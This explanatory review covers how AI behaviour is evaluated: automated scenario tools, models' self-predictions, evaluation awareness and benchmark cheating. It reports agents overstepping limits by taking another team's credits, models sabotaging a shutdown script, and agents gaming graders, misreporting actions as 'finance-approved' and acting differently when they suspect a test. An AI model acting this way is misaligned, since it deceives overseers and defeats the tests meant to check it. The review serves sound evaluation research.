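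Bloom measures one behaviour that the evaluator describes in advance, with example transcripts if available. It works out what would count as the behaviour, writes a set of scenarios, runs them and scores the results. The main output is the share of runs in which the behaviour is clearly present.

When Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025, it compared scores from 11 judge models with human ratings of 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It therefore ranked the transcripts in much the same order as people did, but its threshold for "clearly present" could still be too high or too low, which would make the measured rate wrong.

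Even with a perfect judge, the results would still depend on the choice of scenarios. An auditor that changes its approach until it gets a result will find more bad behaviour than ordinary users encounter, and it may have quite different conversations with two models. Järviniemi and colleagues note that simulated environments are much cheaper than handmade ones but less structured and possibly of lower quality.

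Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide some evidence on whether models behave similarly in automatically written scenarios and in existing tests. They didn't use Petri or Bloom, but had a language model write new scenarios from descriptions of the tests. Across eight tests and one held-out set, the average correlation between a model's behaviour in the new scenarios and in the originals was only 0.14. It was much higher (0.56) on the held-out set, which covered harmful acts by office agents. Giving the generator the original questions didn't help. Evaluators should therefore treat a rate measured on automatically written scenarios as applying only to those scenarios, and settle on one set before comparing models.

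### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how it behaves would take much less work than measuring its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment tested how well models predict their own behaviour. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation covered several situations; the one on giving up correct answers, for example, covered different academic subjects. The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each situation, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. They tested 12 model configurations from six companies, including three frontier models both with and without reasoning.

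| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

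Models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless for telling which situations were worse. The exact questions helped, but models did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general idea of how AI assistants behave but little special knowledge of themselves. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the data couldn't rule out a small improvement.

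Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. Models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical agent. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

When nobody can test a model directly, other models' behaviour is the best substitute, but it also fails in some cases. It had no predictive value (−0.09) on a test of whether agents follow company policy, where models differ most. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some of their predictions about themselves, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something should carry very little weight in a release decision.

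### Are these studies good science?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits, relied on striking anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory. They also criticised the lack of control conditions and the use of language that implies more than the evidence supports, such as describing an output as if it revealed a plan.

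The criticism about controls was justified in at least one prominent case. Researchers reported that models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish some maths problems. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, follow-up work found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. A model may not have known that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

One reply is that a single example can be enough, depending on the claim. If a company says its safeguards prevent blackmail, one transcript of blackmail refutes it, however contrived the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this use of contrived tests, but they do not accept using them to infer why the model resorted to blackmail or how often it would.

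The 2026 studies also changed their methods in response. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their questions in advance, varied conditions independently and reported uncertainty. They called behaviour "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned" because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values are the cause. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared matched versions of each task and used a program to score actions.

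Loaded language remains common elsewhere. Some models in Sehwag and colleagues' tests justified using the forbidden tool as good for the organisation. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that such models may be developing misaligned goals of their own, but a written justification is weak evidence for that. The complaint about theory also still applies. Järviniemi and colleagues say they had hoped to test explicit accounts of how models make decisions but failed to produce any.

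### Four explanations for one bad action

The agent that took another team's credits may have misunderstood the rules, or it may have understood them but given more weight to its instruction to keep the service running. It may have treated the situation as a story and played a ruthless assistant, or it may have a stable tendency to take resources when they are useful. Each explanation predicts a different response when the evaluator changes the situation, and data from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are relevant to all four.

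| Explanation | A change that should matter | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Clearer rules | Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points. But in 69 of 83 audited cases, the agent had opened a document that set the limits before it acted |
| Following the task instruction too far | A reminder of the rules, or an approved way to report that the task is blocked | With the approved route blocked, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of these changes cut this to 4 of 18 |
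| Role-play | A less dramatic story | Adding existential stakes made almost no difference, but subtler role-play remains possible |
| Stable tendency | Very little: the behaviour should recur across tasks and wordings | Two models accounted for most cases, but so did three of the seven tasks |

The best-supported explanation for the behavior on these tasks is probably that some models put finishing the job above following the rules. In 74 of the 83 audited cases, the agent tried the approved route first. Putting the job first is less worrying than a drive to acquire resources, but the other team still loses its credits. Some agents also described the result falsely, for example by calling a transfer "finance-approved" when it wasn't. That could be deception or the kind of careless summary that models also produce on harmless tasks.

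The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. Better documentation would help with confusion, and a way to report blocked tasks would help with excessive focus on the job. If the cause is role-play, the behavior may be much rarer in real use than in the test. A stable tendency would be the most serious cause because it could appear in untested situations.

To separate them, researchers need theories of how models decide that make predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. For example, if a model hides a message to avoid being replaced, the threat of replacement should matter much more when hiding the message could prevent it than when the decision is already final. Järviniemi and colleagues' main regression can't test this because it adds the effect of the threat to the effect of whether hiding the message would work, with no term for their interaction. They have published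 their transcripts, so others could add that term.

Such a test also requires knowing what the model believed. If it missed the sentence stating that the decision was final, its behaviour is not evidence of its goals. Researchers could take a separate copy of the model at the point of action and ask it what would happen next under each option. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they could also look for the belief there. Asking about the situation may work better than asking a model about its own character, but researchers should check this on cases where they already know the answer.

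Working out what each theory predicts in hundreds of environments would take people too long. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest giving that work to language models, once people have stated the theories precisely. They also recommend studying milder and more ambiguous behaviour, such as whether an assistant mentions a message that makes it look bad. Such behaviour happens often enough to measure without repeatedly rewriting the scenario. A good final test would be to fit each theory on ten environments, publish its predictions for an eleventh that someone else has built, and then run that environment.

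## When the model recognises the test

A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves in it much as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the results misleading if it changes how the model acts. A model that recognised every test but acted exactly as it would anywhere else would still produce sound results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance*.

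### Which way the result shifts

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the two shifts that worry people most. A model may sandbag on a capability test, or act more safely in a behaviour test than it would elsewhere. Both make the model look less dangerous than it is.

Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in comparable moments of real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

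The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Runs succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model guessed correctly, but 22.8 percent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, presumably because a warning then looks like something to ignore. When Hsu and Arnesen told the model that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved performance substantially, in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so part of the gap may be due to the test being harder.

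Recognition is less of a problem for most capability tests than for propensity tests. A model that recognises a hacking exercise still has to break into the system. A propensity test measures what the model chooses to do, and the belief that the situation isn't real, or that someone is grading it, changes its reasons for choosing.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the main exception, because a model may refuse or hold back. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a finding from evaluators who planted fake labels in GPT-5's tasks. The model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and its final output rarely mentioned the label. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score if the model then looks for the grader. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

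### Three ways to measure awareness

The simplest method is to count the runs in which the model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this for models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3 percent of runs, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the team couldn't see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

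This count misses anything the model doesn't put into words, and some of what it phrases unusually. During training, OpenAI's o3 began to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. The count can also be too high, since models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real.

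Evaluators can instead ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which nine models judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half of them tests and half real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. Ordinary chats were harder to classify, with the best models scoring 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans 0.81.

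Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can tell a test from real use, but not whether it would have considered this during the task without being asked. The question itself also gave some models a clue, and all of them guessed "test" too often. Souly and colleagues reduced this bias by showing a model two transcripts and asking which was more likely to be the test, so a general habit of answering "test" gave no advantage.

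The remaining method looks for awareness in the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts, one version saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction v, scaled to length 1, and scored any new prompt x by how far its activations a(x) lie along it:

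score(x) = a(x) · v

A low score means that the prompt looks like a test. In all six open models studied, the score at the best layer separated real chats from test prompts with an accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

They then compared these scores with what the models wrote. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs, and the correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction gave at least as strong a correlation. Heidari and colleagues conclude that internal and stated awareness are only weakly connected. That may be right, but all 1,000 prompts were tests from one honesty benchmark, and the models rarely commented on being tested, which left little variation to correlate.

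A probe of this kind can detect the style of test questions rather than the model's awareness of being tested. Even if the model does internally distinguish tests from real use, that distinction may not affect its behaviour. Only evaluators with access to activations can look for it.

### The developers' figures

The level of test awareness reported in developers' system cards depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 0.8 percent for stated awareness and 6.5 percent for unstated awareness.

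In November 2026, Anthropic published a much higher figure, quoted by cheema, for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The 6.5 percent figure came from a different method, so the useful comparison is the rise from 32 to 43 percent.

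cheema's complaint is that the card gives almost no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. If the judge is right, awareness affected a substantive choice in over two-fifths of the transcripts. Readers need to know whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

### Evidence that awareness changes behaviour

The best-known causal evidence comes from a study that OpenAI and the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research published in September 2025. The researchers measured how often o3 took *covert actions*, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information", and edited the model's written reasoning to see whether the rate changed. It rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages about being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. Since the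 researchers decided which runs to edit, differences between scenarios can't explain the result. The true effect could still be larger or smaller, because deleting a sentence about a test may not remove the model's belief that it is being tested.

The study also found that the share of alignment-test runs with stated awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. The training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, this kind of awareness stayed at zero.

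In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked at this training run more closely. They studied *metagaming*, any reasoning about grading or oversight that comes from outside the scenario's story, whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. Metagaming increased on capability tests as well. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in at least one scenario metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

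More metagaming did not reliably lead to better behaviour. In one scenario, the model filled in a private survey about its future powers and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over the training run, it reasoned more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

In another scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between late capability training and the released model. Safety training may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons, or it may have taught it to stop mentioning the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

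They found metagaming in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in 0.03 percent of ChatGPT turns. Hsu and Arnesen's figures for real use are hundreds of times higher, but they looked only at moments with a warning or a similar trigger, which probably resemble tests more than everyday work does.

Newer models may react more strongly to being told they are in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding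 that mentioning an evaluation changes little, but peralice's line also gave the models a hint about what the benchmark measures.

### More realistic tests

Evaluators can try to make the test harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues found that Petri, the automated auditing tool, often invented implausible tools and fake-looking results. They built a scaffold on top of Petri that copies the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To test the scaffold, they used it to simulate sessions from summaries of their own real coding tasks, then asked models to distinguish the simulated sessions from the originals. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and most models did worse than chance.

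The scaffold worked less well in the scenarios that mattered, where the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Models still recognised these tests, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore separate *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from fake-looking details, from *task-driven* awareness, which comes from the task itself. Better software can reduce only the environment-driven kind. They argue that task-driven suspicion does little harm if the same tasks also come up in real use, since the model would be suspicious there too. This argument is reasonable for common tasks, but it is weak when the test simulates a crisis that no model has ever faced.

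Petri can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. If the model says it suspects a test, the auditor may go back and try another approach, so the final branch of the conversation tends to be one where the model voiced no suspicion. Souly and colleagues report awareness in the last branch, in any branch and on average across branches, which lets readers see the effect of this selection.

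According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Tests built from real use

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* starts from real conversations and has a new model continue them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed about as much test awareness in these simulations as in real use, and much more in traditional tests. This is probably the strongest result for any remedy.

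The evidence that the simulations also predict misbehaviour is weaker. OpenAI examined categories of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models. The simulation's estimate was more accurate than the previous model's real-use rate in 8 of 11 such categories, and more accurate than an estimate from deliberately challenging prompts in 4 of 4. If two methods were equally good, one would still do better than the other in at least 8 of 11 categories about 11 percent of the time.

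Ordinary traffic also gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic, and OpenAI itself recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks. Simulated tools can still reveal to the model that it is being tested if they give inconsistent answers. Anthropic combines the approaches by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and giving them realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

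### Turning awareness down from inside

A developer can also *steer* the model, which means adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. When Anthropic suppressed directions linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its other behaviour changed little. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use, and steering removed a working safeguard.

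*Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar pattern in its notes on the Mythos Preview card, where steering made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even after steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6.

Steering has technical limits too. Heidari and colleagues could steer models to mention tests more often, but steering the other way did not reliably reduce these mentions, which were already rare. Strong steering also damaged the models, and Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings. An evaluator should therefore apply the same steering on real tasks to see what it breaks, and repeat the test while steering in random directions with equal strength. If random steering raises misbehaviour just as much, lower awareness isn't the explanation.

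### Why aware and unaware runs are not comparable

Sorting the runs by whether the model says it is being tested, then comparing the two groups, is easy but doesn't measure the effect of awareness, because the scenario influences both awareness and behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator runs a dramatic scenario and a dull one 100 times each. The model recognises the test in 80 of the dramatic runs and 20 of the dull ones. It misbehaves in 20 percent of the dramatic runs and 2 percent of the dull ones, whether or not it recognises the test. Pooling the runs gives a misbehaviour rate of 16.4 percent when the model is aware of the test and 5.6 percent when it is not. Awareness appears to nearly triple misbehaviour, although it has no effect. If the model instead recognised the less tempting scenario more often, awareness would appear to reduce misbehaviour.

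Comparing runs of the same scenario removes this distortion but leaves another. A run in which the model starts to consider the bad action may also be one in which it thinks hard enough to notice the test. Evaluators therefore need to change whether the model believes it is being tested in randomly chosen runs, by editing its reasoning or adding a sentence to the prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues randomly varied whether the scenario implied that a person would review the model's actions. This was not among the factors with the largest effects, though expecting human review isn't quite the same as believing the scenario is a test.

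### Bounding the rate

Without such an experiment, an evaluator can still say how bad things could be. Suppose the model shows awareness in 30 percent of runs, and misbehaves in 2 percent of the other 70 percent. Let x be the rate at which the aware runs would have gone wrong had the model *not* noticed the test. The overall rate without awareness is then

R = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × x = 1.4% + 0.3x

| Assumption about the aware runs | x | Overall rate |
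|---|---|---|
| The model would never have misbehaved | 0% | 1.4% |
| It would have behaved as in the unaware runs | 2% | 2.0% |
| It would have misbehaved five times as often | 10% | 4.4% |
| It would have misbehaved half the time | 50% | 16.4% |
| It would always have misbehaved | 100% | 31.4% |

An evaluator who discards the runs in which the model recognised the test and reports 2 percent has assumed the second row without saying so. That assumption is optimistic if the scenarios the model recognises are also the most tempting ones. The last row is very unlikely, but the data don't exclude it.

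The range widens further if the model sometimes recognises the test without saying so. Suppose it did this in half of the "unaware" runs and never misbehaved in that half. All the misbehaviour then comes from the remaining 35 percent of all runs, where the rate is 4 percent instead of 2, and the upper limit for the whole set rises to 66.4 percent.

### What to report

An evaluator should report the rate of stated awareness for each model and scenario, and say whether the full reasoning was visible and what happened to abandoned branches. The evaluator should also report the rates of misbehaviour in aware and unaware runs separately, with the range of overall rates they imply. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest also recording what the model thought the test was for. If the evaluator tried to change the model's belief, the report should give the size and direction of the effect.

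Some evaluators have published less because models often recognised their tests. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail and crime scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was in a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. Both were right not to draw a conclusion if awareness was that common. But publishing the results with the awareness rates would let others check that judgement and compare later models.

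### Research on unstated awareness

Much depends on a trustworthy measure of when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are checking candidate detectors against cases where o3 still mentions the test openly, while such cases exist. Researchers could also train a model to recognise a hidden marker, behave well whenever it appears and never mention it. They would then know in which runs the model had recognised the marker, and could count how many of those a detector catches. The examples of real use should match the tests in style, so that the detector can't succeed on style alone.

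A detector that passed could be run on the log-falsification scenario to check whether the model still recognises the test after it has stopped saying so. If unstated awareness were rare, the upper limits above would shrink. If it were common but suppressing it did not change the model's behaviour, evaluators could put less effort into making tests realistic. If suppressing it brought the misbehaviour back, a low score on a behaviour test would be weak grounds for releasing a model. Developers would have to avoid training against the detector, because a model could learn to escape detection while remaining just as aware of the test.

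## Running the evaluation and reading the transcripts

In AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for testing agents, the error message from a failed tool call could show a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave away that the model was being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers noticed this only later. The flaw could not be detected from the scores, but reading a few transcripts with failed tool calls would probably have caught it.

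### The order of work

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to start small and look for faults throughout the run, not only at the end. In practice, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Run a few tasks and check that the scores are close to what published results would suggest.
2. Open the logs and check that nothing is missing.
3. Fix what is broken and try a larger batch, repeating this until the setup works.
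4. Run the full evaluation.
5. Read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and search the rest with software.
6. Rerun the parts that a fault affected, and record the fault, the change and its effect on the score.

Selective reruns can bias the result. Suppose a model solves a task in five of ten runs, and the evaluator then finds a minor fault that affected all ten without changing any outcome. The evaluator should rerun all ten, because rerunning only the five failures would turn two or three of them into successes by chance and raise the success rate from 50 to about 75 percent.

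### What to log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into what the agent received, what it did and the result. Evaluators also need to record the setup, or nobody will be able to interpret the log a year later.

| What to record | A question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Every instruction and tool description the model received | Did the rules forbid the shortcut it took? |
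| Its outputs, tool calls, tool results, error messages and any visible reasoning | Did the tools work? |
| Times, tokens used and the reason the run stopped | Did it fail or run out of budget? |
| The grader's input, rubric and verdict | Was the failure real? |
| Model version, provider, settings and version of the test code | Could another team repeat the run? |
| The purpose of the run (debugging, tuning or final) | Does it belong in the reported score? |

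Recording the instructions is harder than it sounds, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company serving the model may each add some. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. An evaluator who saved only the benchmark's prompt would have missed the conflict.

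### Faults that an average hides

Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 runs. The transcripts show that it refused in 12 of the 60 failures, lacked a tool in 10, ran out of tokens in 8 and got the task wrong in 30. In 5 of the 40 passes, it looked up the answer. So there are 35 genuine successes, 30 genuine failures and 35 runs that don't show whether the model can do the task. In a working setup, it might have scored from 35 to 70 percent.

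| Fault | Signs in the transcript | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, drifts to another activity or declares the task unsolvable | Report refusals separately, or test a version without safeguards |
| Broken tool | "Command not found", a missing software package, or the same failing call again and again | Repair the tool and rerun |
| Timeout | A connection error, or a run that the clock cut off | Fix the connection or allow more time |
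| Resource limit | The run stops in the middle of useful work | Raise the limit, or state it with the score |
| Degraded model | Perhaps garbled text or malformed tool calls, often nothing obvious | Compare scores with the developer's and investigate large gaps |

These faults can change scores substantially. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which Transluce raised performance by 10 percent just by installing missing software packages. On HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, a scoring bug understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent.

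A degraded model is probably the hardest fault to spot. Whoever serves the model may have compressed it to save money, formatted its prompts wrongly or changed a setting without notice. The transcripts may then look like those of a weaker model. Comparing scores with the developer's helps only if the two setups are similar, since a different scaffold can change a score far more than compression does.

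Finding a fault in many failed runs doesn't prove that it caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also checking how often it occurs in runs that succeeded. If tool errors, for example, are just as common in successful runs, they probably did little harm. The best test is to repair the tool and run the tasks again.

### Cheating

An agent can also score well by exploiting a loophole. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that the score is misleading either way, and that models that respect a task's intent look worse than those that don't.

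CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example online. Contamination of training data is different because it happens before the test. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. CAISI used language models to search its old transcripts for both, and people then confirmed every successful case.

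| Test | What some agents did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Knocked out the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. The averages also hide differences between models. All five cases of passing SWE-bench tests without a real fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which tried 498 tasks once each, and they added about one percentage point to its score. Both successful code look-ups CAISI found on the same benchmark came from another OpenAI model, o3. Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess the hidden text on at least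 one Cybench task, but none of the guesses worked.

Low rates in these old logs are weak evidence about other tests or newer models. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15 percent. In 2026 the UK's AISI checked whether three recent OpenAI models and two from Anthropic cheated in hacking exercises. All of them attempted to, according to an AISI finding quoted by CyberScoop. They did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so reviewers have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote. AISI tested its automated monitor on cases that people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds too.

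CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how evaluators can delete files that reveal the solution, restore the test files before grading and add checks that the agent can't see. They can also write clearer rules. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for agents to download the software's source code. The new rules allow agents to download the source code but ban looking up analyses of the vulnerability. With clearer instructions, CAISI's review tool also raised fewer false alarms.

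### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made one of the best-known measures of AI progress almost unusable for a new model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The estimate depends on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated:

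| Cheating runs | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes within the rules half the time? |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are the tasks it completes half the time in runs where it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing score half the time, by any means? |

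Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly in two runs, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. METR then fits a curve to such results across tasks of different lengths.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which suits a customer who needs the work done properly. But this may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a loophole. That is a serious drawback when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability.

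Leaving the runs out avoids bias only if the model would have done about as well in them as in the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look too capable. METR also lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

If evaluators count cheating as success, they measure a model's ability to satisfy the grader. Finding loopholes is a real skill that an attacker would value. But a model that extracts the expected answer from hidden code may do about as much work on a 20-hour task as on a two-hour one, so the time a human would need is no longer a sensible measure of what the model did.

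None of these numbers measures what the model could do if cheating were impossible. To find that out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, perhaps with clearer instructions, because it believes wording affects how often models cheat. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this largely on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend rather than on its own test.

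### How to analyse transcripts

CAISI found a cheating rate of 0.3 percent on Cybench. At that rate, someone who read 100 random transcripts would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no cheating. Large evaluations produce far more text than people can read. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. Evaluators therefore read a sample and check the rest with *scanners*, which are programs or language models that look for a particular pattern.

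Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the British and American institutes, recommend choosing some transcripts at random and others deliberately. Good candidates for deliberate selection are runs that hit a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Deliberate selection finds faults faster, but only the random sample can show how common they are.

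The next step, known as *coding*, is to sort what the readers found into categories. Readers start with a broad question, such as why the agent failed, and narrow it until each category has a definition and examples of what does and doesn't count. An "other" category helps catch problems that nobody expected.

A simple text search can find standard error messages but is much worse at finding behaviour that models express in many ways. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed some clear refusals. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The model chose the same category as a human researcher for 99 percent of 400 samples.

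That figure is less reassuring than it looks. While reviewing the results, the team noticed models that gave up and called the task unsolvable, so it widened the definition of indirect refusal and rechecked the scanner against the same samples. A fair test of the new version needs transcripts that weren't used to design it, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend.

Refusals are also relatively easy to recognise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels on a plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting script without running any of them. The scanner flagged this as a leaked answer, but a programmer might call it efficient. Which judgement is right depends on what the task was supposed to measure. CAISI found that its scanners became significantly more reliable once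 it gave them the intended solution.

Kirgis and colleagues tried a similar method on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, asking language models whether failed runs had deserved to fail. They also checked the tasks by hand and judged 25 to be faulty. GPT-5 caught 23 of these but also flagged 12 sound tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and flagged 9 sound ones. Both models would be useful for a first pass, with people checking the results. Human checkers sometimes disagree too. A team at Amazon had checked the same tasks by hand and reached a different verdict on 9 of them.

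After Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would solve a task five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent across 13 models. The models' true reliability may be lower, because the scanners examined only failures. Undeserved passes, such as those an agent can get on this benchmark by doing nothing, still counted.

The transcripts also showed differences between models that did not appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable by this measure, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

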